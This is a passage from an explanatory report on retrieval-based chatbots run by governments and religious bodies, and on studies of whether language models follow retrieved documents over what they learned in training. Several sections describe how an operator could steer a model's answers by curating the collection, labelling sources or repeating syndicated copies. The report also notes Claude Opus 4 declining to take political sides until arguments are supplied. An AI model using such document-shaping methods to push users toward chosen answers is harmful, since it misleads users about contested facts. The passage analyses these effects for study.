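Even a chatbot that always agreed with the muftis would not satisfy everyone. Jana argues that a fatwa gets its authority from a qualified scholar who reasons from the sources and takes responsibility for the result. On this view, two scholars' fatwas can both be valid even if they reach opposite conclusions, but a chatbot's text is not a fatwa even if it reaches the same conclusion as a scholar. Retrieval only partly answers this objection. A chatbot that shows a mufti's ruling unchanged passes on a fatwa, but one that combines three rulings into a new paragraph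 produces text that none of the muftis wrote.

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state's fatwa authority, opposes using AI to interpret the Quran. This objection would apply to the branch of Fanar-Sadiq that explains what verses mean, and perhaps to legal answers that depend on them. It would not apply to the verse lookup, since fetching a stored verse involves no interpretation.

Others accept AI as an aid. Jana cites the scholar Shoaib Malik, who thinks carefully regulated AI could complement scholars' work and make religious knowledge easier to reach. Abbas and colleagues likewise say their system doesn't replace qualified scholars or issue binding fatwas. Such a disclaimer may do little to change how people use the system. Shahzad and colleagues worry about "fatwa shopping", in which someone keeps asking until they get the answer they want. Chatbots with different collections would make this very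 easy.

Malaysia has unusually clear rules about which religious rulings are binding. Fatwas are usually advisory, but a Malaysian state's fatwa becomes binding within the state once its ruler consents and the government publishes it in the official gazette. National rulings remain advisory unless a state adopts them. Ab Razak, Nasrul and Abbas (2026), in *Towards a Sharīʿah-Compliant Framework for AI-Supported Fatwa in Malaysian Hajj Management*, propose building a chatbot for pilgrims around these rules. Mistakes on the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, can invalidate a rite or require a compensatory sacrifice, and pilgrims often need an answer quickly.

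Under the proposal, every ruling in the collection would carry labels for its state, its date and whether it is binding or advisory. A pilgrim from Selangor would by default get the Shafi'i position gazetted there. Where rulings differ, the chatbot would point this out and pass the question to an accredited mufti. It would also give no answer below a set threshold and keep a log of errors for auditors.

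This design also follows one school, but a pilgrim can see whose ruling it is. It suits a country where the law already settles which authority comes first. A chatbot for Muslims in Canada or Britain would have no gazette to follow, so its operator would have to pick a school or ask the user.

The plan has not been implemented. As of early 2026, according to Ab Razak and colleagues, no official AI system gave fatwa guidance in Malaysian hajj management. They also point out that state websites differ in how promptly they publish rulings and how well they label them. A chatbot that searched these sites as they are now could give a pilgrim an outdated ruling or one from another state.

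## When a model follows a document that contradicts its training

Whether a chatbot searches fatwas, a party archive or a passport office's pages, its operator depends on the model to give the retrieved answer, even if it learned a different one in training. Since 2021, researchers have tested whether models do this by showing them documents that contradict what they learned and counting how often they give each answer. The early results seemed to conflict.

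### Swapped names and rewritten passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created contradictions by taking a passage that contained the answer to a question and replacing that answer with another name wherever it appeared. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, they replaced Germany with Taiwan. When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

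They measured this with a memorization ratio, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage:

M = learned answers / (learned answers + document's answers)

If a model gives the learned answer 30 times, the document's answer 50 times and something else 20 times, M is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. The ratio excludes the 20 other answers, although the model failed to follow the document in those cases too. Such answers were common, and the researchers' main model rarely gave the document's answer more than half the time.

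*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes these results as seven models ignoring the document about 47% of the time on average. That average isn't in the 2021 paper, whose figures vary widely. For the main model, M was 29.5% on questions from its training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Another model, trained on questions about news stories, gave the learned answer up to 75% of the time. On questions from the training set, M also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

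Training on poor search results also raised the ratio. If the passages a model sees in training often lack the answer, it gets better results by relying on memory, and it keeps doing so even when a later passage contains the answer.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that replacing a name in a passage leaves the rest of the passage supporting the old answer. They replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" and got a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT still answered that the capital was Washington.

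The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch. They asked a model a question without any documents and recorded its answer and the background it gave. They then picked a different answer of the same kind and told ChatGPT to write a passage supporting it. One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions its royal palace and its listing on the government's website. Another model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since it had no firm answer to contradict. For ChatGPT, about 7,900 of 14,267 trivia questions remained.

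In a test that gave models two passages contradicting their learned answer to each question and none supporting it, ChatGPT kept its learned answer in only 3.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.9% and Google's PaLM2 in 15.8%. The often-quoted figure that models follow the context 96% of the time seems to be ChatGPT's result, 100 minus 3.7.

Much of the difference between the 2021 results and those of Xie and colleagues comes from how the researchers created the conflict. Xie and colleagues also tried name-swapping on their eight models. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 tended to keep the learned answer when they read a passage with a swapped name, and to give it up when they read a rewritten passage. Differences between the models may also matter, since the 2021 models were much smaller than ChatGPT and their developers had trained them specifically to answer from a passage.

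Jeripity Venkata also overstates the gap between the two headline figures, putting it at 49 points by subtracting 47 from 96. The 47% is how often models kept the learned answer, while the 96% is how often they dropped it. Models that kept the learned answer 47% of the time dropped it the other 53%, so they followed the document at most 53% of the time. The gap between 53% and 96% is 43 points.

Passages rewritten to fit a false figure are a better guide to how a chatbot would treat the invented unemployment bulletin than passages where only the figure is changed. Suppose a tester changes only the unemployment figure in a newspaper article, from 8% to 3%. The article still describes crowded job centres and emergency benefits, and a model that answers 8% may be picking up on those details. A real bulletin reporting 3% would describe a healthy labour market throughout. The statistics office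 wouldn't need any skill at propaganda to write it, because ordinary official prose already fits its own figures. A test based on swapped figures would therefore make the chatbot look more resistant to the bulletin than it is.

### A single document in newer models

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that earlier experiments mixed up three situations: a model that only receives a document, a model that has already given its own answer, and a model whose instructions specify which source to use. The 2026 paper tests all three on two open models (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

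The questions came from PopQA, a set of trivia questions built from the database Wikidata. Many are about who directed or wrote something. Jeripity Venkata chose 450 questions, 150 from each of three groups based on monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, and paired each with one false sentence. For example, one sentence was that *Breaking Bad* was directed by John Farrow, who died decades before the series was made.

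| Condition | What the model received | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No document | The question | 2,250 |
| Single document | The false sentence and the question | 2,250 |
| Reminder | A note of what the model had answered before, the false sentence and the question | 2,250 |
| Earlier turn | A conversation in which the model had already answered, then a message with the false sentence and the question again | 2,220 |
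| Choice of source | The false sentence and the question, with an instruction to use either the document or the model's own knowledge | 1,000 |

The fourth condition left out six questions because their false names were far more obscure than the subjects. The total is 9,970 calls. The table below shows how often each model gave the answer in the false sentence.

| Model | Single document | Reminder | Earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
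| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

With a single document, four of the five models nearly always gave its answer, usually even when that answer was absurd. One of the 450 false sentences named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Claude followed all but about four of the 450. Llama followed fewer, and the ones it didn't follow were mostly those where it had learned the right answer and sometimes those where the claim was impossible.

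These rates don't show that the models treated the sentences as true. A sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, in which the expected answer is whatever the text contains. The distinction makes little difference to the operator of an approved collection, because a citizen who asks for the unemployment rate would get 3% either way, with no sign that the model had learned 8%.

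### When the model has already answered

Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 14 points less often when their own answer was already in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata inserted the model's original answer as its previous turn. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

Telling the model in a single message what it had said before had much less effect. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time after such a reminder, almost the same as with no reminder. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat a reminder as information from the user and not as something they said themselves. But only the longer conversation warned that the new source disagreed, which may have caused part of the drop.

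DeepSeek kept its learned answer in only about 21% of cases. It followed the document in 53.4% and gave neither answer in 25.5%, often because it hedged, so the 53.4% figure alone makes its resistance look stronger than it was.

A government chatbot could create such a conversation by accident. Suppose a citizen asks whether it is hard to find work in the country. The router classifies this as small talk and skips the search, and the model mentions that unemployment is around 8%. The citizen then asks for the exact rate, and this time the search finds the bulletin, which gives 3%. Both figures are now in the prompt. Based on these results, Claude or GPT-5.5 would still usually switch to 3%, but less reliably than if the citizen had asked for the rate first.

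An operator could reduce the risk by having the chatbot run a search for every question that touches on official business. Leaving the chatbot's earlier answers out of the prompt would also work, but then it could no longer follow the conversation.

### Well-known facts

The models kept to what they had learned in training more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. The next table shows how often they followed the context after an earlier turn, grouped by views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

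| Model | 27 to 373 views a month | 379 to 2,864 | 2,893 to 492,490 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

(The discussion in the paper gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results table gives that figure for the obscure ones.)

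Jeripity Venkata also fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of following the document from the number of views:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log(v + 1)

Here p is the probability that a model gives the document's answer, v is the number of monthly page views, and α and β are estimated from the data. A negative β means that models follow the document less often as the subject gets better known. β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50 across the five models. For Claude it was −0.39, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm multiplies the odds of following the document by about 0.68. If Claude follows the document on 90% of questions at one level of popularity, it does so on about 86% when the logarithm is one unit higher. Gemini's result is less certain than the others because it disappears in some versions of the analysis.

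Page views are a stand-in for how often a fact appeared in the training text, which outsiders can't count. They may also indicate whether the model learned the fact at all. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek only 39.6%, so many of the "learned" answers were wrong and some were probably guesses. A guess should be easier for a document to override than a learned fact. Llama's results fit this explanation. After a reminder, it followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference, and the main regression didn't control for whether the first answer was correct.

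Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its learned answer and one contradicting it. On the most popular questions, it kept the learned answer about 80% of the time. Longpre and colleagues found that their model accepted a swapped-in name more often if the name was a famous person's, though mainly on questions close to those in its training data.

How well known a fact was hardly mattered when the newer models received only a document. Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the false sentence on 98.7% of the best-known facts. Llama, however, followed it on 94.7% of the most obscure facts but 72.0% of the best-known.

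Far more articles report unemployment in the United States than in a small country. If popularity works for statistics as it does for films, a small country's bulletin would override the learned figure more easily in a long conversation. But unlike a film's director, an unemployment rate changes every month, so a model could reasonably give up an old figure for a newer one, however often it saw the old one in training. Jeripity Venkata found no difference in behavior for facts about frequently edited Wikidata entries. However, edits to a film's entry are mostly editorial work, so this result doesn't establish what happens with facts that change.

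### Document or memory

The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect in the study. Jeripity Venkata asked each model 100 of the questions twice, with the same false sentence each time. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

With the first instruction, all five models gave the document's answer 100% of the time. (The breakdown by popularity goes as low as 91%, probably because the overall rate leaves out replies that gave neither answer.) With the second, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the document's answer 6% to 12% of the time. Gemini had earlier kept following the document even after giving its own answer. This result shows that it can recall the learned answer when a document contradicts it, but normally follows the document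 unless told otherwise. Llama and DeepSeek followed the second instruction much less often.

The operator of an approved collection uses something like the first instruction, and a citizen can type something like the second, such as "Leave the bulletin aside. What do you know about unemployment here?" In a deployed chatbot, the operator's instruction is usually in a system prompt, which software places before the conversation and the user doesn't see. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt and never gave a model both instructions at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which one a model would follow.

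The study has other limits. It is a preprint by a single author, and it uses one-sentence documents and English trivia questions, mostly about films and books, which are far from the disputed political questions a state might care about most. The scoring required matching text of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname. Jeripity Venkata also didn't compare coherent passages with clumsy ones, so the explanation for why the older papers disagree rests on those papers' own results.

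### When a document intrudes on a question for memory

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used full passages instead of single sentences, and the models followed instructions much less reliably. They first asked each model, in several wordings, whether it accepted each of two competing answers to a question. They kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model five kinds of task.

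| Task | What the model has to do | Answer that counts as correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's |
| Document only | Answer from the passage and ignore other knowledge | The passage's |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | The learned one |
| Memory and document | Combine its own knowledge with a contradicting passage | Both |
| Two documents | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both |

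The passages also differed in plausibility. Suppose a model has learned that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. One passage gives the same cause, a plausible contradiction gives the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one gives a dance party. Some plausible passages also explained why their answer was right.

On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 gave the learned answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it. A plausible contradiction reduced this to 33.7%, even though the model's instructions were to ignore the passage. An implausible one reduced it to 71.8%. The smaller open models showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8% to 48.5% with a plausible contradiction, and to 28.1% when the passage included an explanation for its claim.

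GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's trivia test, giving the document's answer only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. It is a newer model, but the documents were also much weaker, and a realistic passage with supporting detail seems harder to ignore. Jeripity Venkata drew false names at random and put each in a bare sentence. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from existing sets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so some of those passages may have been right.

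In the unemployment example, a citizen might ask the chatbot to set aside the official figures and give its own estimate. The software would probably still search and put the bulletin in the prompt, because the question is about unemployment. On these results, the model could easily give the bulletin's 3% as its own estimate, and the citizen might then take the answer for independent confirmation of the bulletin. A bulletin with a figure of 0% would probably have less influence, because that is harder to believe.

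Models can also fail to follow a document when told to. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its training. The five models in the trivia test had followed the same kind of instruction almost perfectly. The format may explain part of the difference, because Sun and colleagues asked models to choose from four options, and a longer implausible passage contains more that conflicts with a model's training. An operator who tests a chatbot with short, simple statements could therefore overestimate how closely it follows the documents.

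The evidence on this point is less consistent for Mistral-7B, one of the small models. In the main experiment, it scored 65.3% on the document-only task when the passage agreed with what it had learned and 28.5% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The order reversed in an additional test of how forcefully to word the instruction, where it scored 44.8% with the agreeing passage and 57.5% with the contradiction. The wording made little difference on the memory-only task, where Mistral gave the learned answer 15.3% of the time after a neutral instruction and 23.1% after one telling it that it "MUST" obey.

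Models followed a contradicting passage more when it included an explanation. On the document-only task, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 47.2% to 57.4%. But repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version worked about as well or better, and did less harm to the memory-only task. A statistics office could make the chatbot more likely to give 3% by explaining its method in the bulletin or by repeating the same statement several times. Contradictions hardly affected copying, so a chatbot that displays the relevant sentence word for word avoids most of the problem.

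Contradictions can also distort test results. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade written answers against a reference. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache and the model repeated this, as instructed. The reply included the reference answer, that people can treat a toothache at home, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If the grader has learned that unemployment is 8%, it might mark 3% as an error even though the bulletin supports it. The operator would then think the chatbot was ignoring its documents when it was following them.

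### Two documents that disagree

When approved documents disagree, a model is much more likely to keep the answer it learned in training if one of them supports that answer. GPT-4 kept its learned answer in 8.9% of cases when Xie and colleagues showed it only contradicting passages, and in 65.4% when they showed it one passage on each side. With two passages against the learned answer and one for it, the rate was 50.3%. ChatGPT kept its learned answer less often than GPT-4 with one passage on each side, in 43.0% of cases.

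A government that wants its chatbot to answer 3% therefore has good reason to keep every document that gives 8% out of the collection. Adding a central bank report that gives 8% would introduce another opinion and also support the figure the model already learned. An independent auditor's reports could have the same effect.

A document that supports the model's learned answer can be very short. When Xie and colleagues cut the supporting passage down to the bare answer, ChatGPT still chose that answer 43.9% of the time, about as often as with the full passage. When they cut the contradicting passage in the same way, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%. So a footnote giving the learned figure of 8% might be enough to make a model return to it, while a contradicting figure of 3% with no text around it might not be enough to replace it.

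The order of the passages also mattered, though not in the same direction for every model. PaLM2 kept its learned answer in 38.6% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 72.2% when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, and the order had little effect on GPT-4.

### Who published it

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a model's choice between two documents depends on who published them. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other subjects from the NeoQA dataset, so that a model's training wouldn't favour either answer. They then made several versions of each subject's description, changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other on a single point.

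The publishers, also invented, included newspapers, government agencies such as a town's civil registry, private individuals with common American names, and social media accounts. The researchers used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They recorded the probability each model assigned to answers A and B, and reversed the order of the tables to cancel out any preference for the first or last one.

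Their measure is the change in a model's probability for answer A when labels are added:

SP = P(A | labelled) − P(A | unlabelled)

Suppose two tables about an invented country give its unemployment rate as 3% (answer A) and 5% (answer B). Without labels, a model assigns probability 0.44 to the letter A, 0.36 to B, and the rest to other words. The researchers rescale the first two probabilities to add up to 1, so P(A) becomes 0.44/0.80, or 0.55. They then attribute the first table to the national statistics office and the second to a local newspaper. If the rescaled P(A) rises to 0.69, SP is the increase of 0.14, or 14 percentage points in favour of the statistics office. Subtracting the unlabelled P(A) removes any preference the model already had for one of the numbers.

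Overall, the models favoured government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Every model favoured a table with a named source over one without, and newspapers with a large circulation over small ones. Operators can therefore influence an answer by how they label their documents, without changing the text. For example, a labelled bulletin from the statistics office has an advantage over an unlabelled newspaper article that is separate from the contents of either.

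Forcing the models to choose doesn't fully explain the effect. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", a sensible response to two equally plausible tables, most models seldom used it. OLMo-2 32B assigned it a probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B assigned it the highest probability, 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% when the tables had labels. The order of publishers stayed the same for 11 models.

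Asking a model which source it finds more credible is less reliable than testing which source it favours in its answers. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as the preference in its answers but significantly stronger. In 38, the model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when answering.

Using invented publishers keeps reputation out of the experiment, but a model's training data includes a good deal about real ones such as Xinhua or the BBC. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A government label might likewise count for less if the model has learned that that government manipulates its statistics. The test also used only English, presented information in tables instead of prose,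 and included none of the large commercial models.

### Many copies of one text

Repetition reversed the models' preference between publishers. Schuster and colleagues gave them one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media that contradicted it. All 13 models favoured the social media version, even when both copies came from the same account and the second therefore added no evidence.

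| How the social media version appeared | Average change from the test without repetition | Version that models favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table with both accounts named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

A change of 30 points would turn a 10-point lead from the government's label into a 20-point deficit. In the third row, the number of sources had much less influence than the number of times the text appeared. Naming two accounts above a single table barely affected the result, while naming one account with two copies of the table reversed it.

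Vector search favours a state whose outlets all print the same text. Suppose the national news agency reports unemployment of 3%, ten newspapers print the report word for word, and all ten versions enter the chatbot's index. Identical passages have identical vectors, so they get the same search score and rank together. If the search returns five passages, all five might be copies, and the model would never receive the central bank's report, which puts unemployment at 5%. If that report does take one of the five places, the model receives four passages with 3% and one with 5%. To a reader, four citations would look like four newspapers confirming the figure, although only one agency had reported it.

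This would follow from ordinary syndication, without any newspaper coordinating with the chatbot's operator, and private news agencies could cause it too. It could also work against the government. If the statistics office corrects its bulletin from 3% to 4%, the correction is a single document, while the old figure remains in ten articles and perhaps in several ministers' speeches. The chatbot might keep giving 3% even though the office wants it to give 4%.

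Telling a model to consider the credibility of its sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't remove it. Further training helped more. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated, and added an instruction about credibility. When a repeated table with no source contradicted the government's table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points.

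An operator can also merge copies of the same article before they reach the model and list the newspapers that ran it above the remaining copy, as in the table's third row. This is easy when the texts match word for word, but harder when each newspaper has changed the headline and cut a paragraph, because the software must then distinguish an edited copy from a separate report that agrees with it.

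## Whether retrieved documents change a model's stance on disputed questions

Governments and religious authorities care about many questions that have no true answer, such as who should own an island or whether a former leader deserves a statue. These differ from questions about an unemployment rate, which has a true value even if two offices disagree about it. The trivia experiments assume that the model learned one answer in training, which the document could displace. On a disputed question, the training data probably contained several answers, and the developer may have trained the model to give balanced replies or to decline. The document may also contain a value judgment, which no evidence could confirm or refute.

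### What counts as a change of stance

Suppose two countries claim the same island. One country's chatbot retrieves a paper in which its foreign ministry claims the island as national territory since 1720. The paper doesn't mention fishing. It could still affect the chatbot's answers in all of these ways:

| Outcome | Question | Invented answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | Whose island is it? | "According to the foreign ministry, the island has been ours since 1720." |
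| Assertion | Whose island is it? | "The island has been ours since 1720." |
| Carry-over | May the neighbour's boats fish there? | "No. Those are our waters, so they would be fishing illegally." |

With attribution, the chatbot attributes the claim to the ministry, so the answer is correct even if the ministry's history is wrong, and the user can decide how far to trust the ministry. With assertion, the chatbot presents the claim as its own. With carry-over, the model extends the ministry's position to a subject the paper doesn't cover, so the operator has never approved the answer and a link to the paper would not support it.

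Studies often record only which side an answer favours, so they don't distinguish between answers that attribute a position to a document and answers that state it as fact. Finding out whether a document also affects answers to other questions requires a separate test, such as asking about fishing with and without a ministry's paper on the disputed question in the prompt.

### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

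In a lecture on her research group's work, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) points out that researchers have barely studied when a document should override what a model learned. One of the group's experiments, *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), compares settled facts with changing and disputed ones. It pairs each of 5,689 questions with two passages that give different answers.

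The researchers sorted the facts by their editing history. Static facts had no recorded edits in Wikidata, and temporal facts had more than one. For disputable facts, they searched Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects for words that one editor had changed and another had changed back. The original word and its replacement became the competing answers. They removed edits by anonymous users to avoid vandalism. They also removed pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. Human annotators then checked the questions, but their agreement was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

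To find out how divided a model was before it read anything, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. From the groups they calculated the semantic entropy:

SE ≈ −(1/V) · Σ log p(g | question), summed over the V groups g

If all the probability falls on one group, SE is 0. If two groups each have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

They also introduced a coherent persuasion score, which compares the model's answers without the passage to its answers with it:

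CP = 1/(R · U) · ΣΣ KL(p_r, p_u)

R is the number of answer groups without the passage, and U is the number with it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p · log(p/q), measures how far apart the probability distributions p and q are. As a simplified example, suppose there are two possible words, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 without the passage and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. It would be 0 if the passage didn't change the probabilities.

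The score doesn't show which way a passage moves a model's answer, so a passage that makes the model hedge can also raise it. Marjanović and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model changed its answer to match the passage ("persuaded") and how often it kept its answer when the passage contradicted it ("stubborn").

| Kind of fact | Llama-2 persuaded | Mistral persuaded | Qwen2 persuaded | Stubborn, across the three models |
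| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 5.4% to 6.9% |
| Temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% | 7.0% to 9.4% |
| Disputable | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 6.5% to 9.4% |

Passages changed answers most often on static facts, which are the least likely to change in reality. Disputable facts came second, and were only two points behind for Qwen2. The coherent persuasion score was lowest on disputable facts for all three models. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was almost unrelated to that score (the correlation was 0.003 for Llama-2 on temporal facts). An operator therefore can't assume that a document will easily change a model's answer when the model is uncertain.

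These results call for some caution. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so "persuasion" often meant that the passage supplied a fact the model had never learned. All three models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and Jeripity Venkata's later test of larger ones found no such difference for frequently edited facts. The disputes also concern single words in an encyclopaedia, which have little in common with a ministry's argument that its country owns an island.

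Augenstein adds that artificial tests exaggerate the role of conflicts, which her group rarely found in text from real searches. Conflicts may be more common in a collection a government has assembled to defend a disputed claim. In the same work, models relied more on passages from fact-checking sites, probably because these are direct and assertive. Whether a passage referred to outside sources was only weakly related to whether a model used it. Official statements are often assertive too, so models might also rely on them more.

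### Arguments for one side

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested models with actual arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, 517 for and 498 against, on 107 disputed questions in American life. Each model had to choose between two positions after reading no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions, and four more answered the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

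The models often strongly favoured one side even when given no arguments. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and question, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Arguments could still change their answers substantially. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against it.

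A single opposing text could undo much of this. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, after reading only criticism of it. Adding one favourable argument reduced the share of negative verdicts to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted answers by more than 50 points on at least one question. Operators thus have the same reason to exclude dissenting documents on disputed questions as on statistics.

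Arguments occasionally backfired. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban.

Triedman and Shmatikov also combine the shifts into an "open-mindedness" score, which is harder to interpret than the shares on individual questions. Read literally, their definition gives no points to a model that goes from 100% in favor to 100% against, although their worked example calculates the shift differently.

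Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose a side when the prompt contained no arguments, declining 83.3% of the time on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even if it included the same number for each side. If a developer trains a model to stay out of politics, an operator's documents may unintentionally lead it to take sides anyway.

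But the prompts asked for one of two positions, and software recorded only the choice. That choice may have indicated which position the supplied arguments supported better, so the test can't distinguish reporting what the arguments support from endorsing it. The test also doesn't measure whether arguments about one question affect answers to another, because every argument concerned the question asked.

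### Retrieved rules and values

Some approved texts state rules without arguing for them. *Align on the Fly* (2023) uses retrieval to make models follow such rules.

Its collection has 957,778 rules. All but about 4,000 are Chinese laws and regulations, and the rest come from school textbooks, professional codes of conduct and a dataset of social norms. If a legal question mentions a province, the search covers national law and that province's law. The researchers tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions with and without the rules. The last column shows the average change in accuracy across the models.

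| Test | Questions | Models that improved | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese law exam | 1,706 | 13 of 15 | +3.3 points |
| Law questions that GPT-4 wrote from the rules | 411 | 15 of 15 | +8.3 points |
| School morality | 741 | 9 of 15 | +0.6 points |
| Everyday social norms | 2,000 | 13 of 15 | +3.7 points |
| Professional ethics questions that GPT-4 wrote from the rules | 264 | 15 of 15 | +3.2 points |

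The largest gain came on law questions that GPT-4 had written from rules in the collection, so the search was likely to find the answer. A model can work out what a law requires without treating the law as just. These gains show that retrieval helps models apply rules, but not that it changes their stance on whether the rules are right. Scores on school morality improved least, perhaps because many of the models could already give the expected answers. A follow-up, *SoFA* (2024), trains models to better follow rules supplied with the question.

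*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) retrieves descriptions of people's values instead. It uses the World Values Survey, which asked 97,221 people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics. A language model summarizes each person's values and, separately, their circumstances, such as age, education and religion. To predict how someone else would answer a survey question, the software finds the 100 respondents in the most similar circumstances. Another model picks the best three, and the software adds their value summaries to the prompt.

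In one case, the person was an unemployed 27-year-old Chinese man with a postgraduate education, and the question was whether the government should stay out of decisions about how many children to have. The search results included a 28-year-old clerk who valued personal autonomy.

The researchers tested the method on six regional surveys and reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement.

| Model | Question only | With the person's circumstances | With three value summaries as well |
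| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 57.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.1% | 56.5% | 59.8% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. Most of the improvement came from describing the person, and the retrieved values added three or four points. The prompt told the model to answer as that person, so a higher score means it predicted that person's opinion better, and its own stance may not have changed.

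In a further test, Seo and colleagues came close to measuring carry-over. They summarized a person's values from their answers to 207 survey questions and had GPT-4o mini predict that person's answers to 52 others. The summary raised the model's accuracy from 61.8% to 68.9%. Models can thus extend a set of values to questions that the text doesn't cover, at least when instructed to. The test doesn't show whether a chatbot given a ministry's paper would do the same without being asked.

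Later work continues both approaches. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, from 2026, also puts value profiles from surveys into the prompt, and reports that they give better predictions than descriptions of people's circumstances. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues train cultural norms into the model.

### State media on disputed territories

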